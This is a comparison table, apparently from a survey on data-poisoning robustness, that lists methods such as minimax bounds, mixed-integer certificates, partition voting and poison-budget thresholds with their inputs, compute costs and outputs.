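| Sep/SD and Sep/Size | Clean data, permitted region, learner | One training run | A ranking of datasets for similar learners, with no error figure |
| Minimax bound | Clean data, permitted region, convex loss | One convex optimisation, harder if a filter learns from the poison | An upper limit on error for every attack, often loose |
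| Exact mixed-integer certificate | Training data, starting parameters, order of the data | An hour or more for about 100 examples | The worst-case error, or a limit on it |
| Voting over partitions | Training data, any type of model | Up to thousands of models | A guarantee for each test point, for the voting learner only |
| Clean examples needed (Lethal Dose Conjecture) | Clean data | Training runs at several sample sizes | The order of magnitude of poison that any learner can tolerate, if the conjecture holds |
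| Floor on poison points | Clean data, permitted region, one bad model | Repeated retraining | The least budget for that model, so far only for hinge loss |
| Threshold τ | Clean data, one bad model | One gradient over the clean data | The least budget for that model with two classes, and a rough guide with more |
| Clean-training score | Clean data, test labels | 100 training runs on CIFAR-10 | A ranking of test points for targeted attacks |
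| Poisoning distance δ | Trained weights | About a second per image for nine wrong labels | A ranking of wrong labels for one test point |
| Label-change bounds | Training data, one test point | A few minutes per test point | A range for the changes that a perfect linear fit requires |
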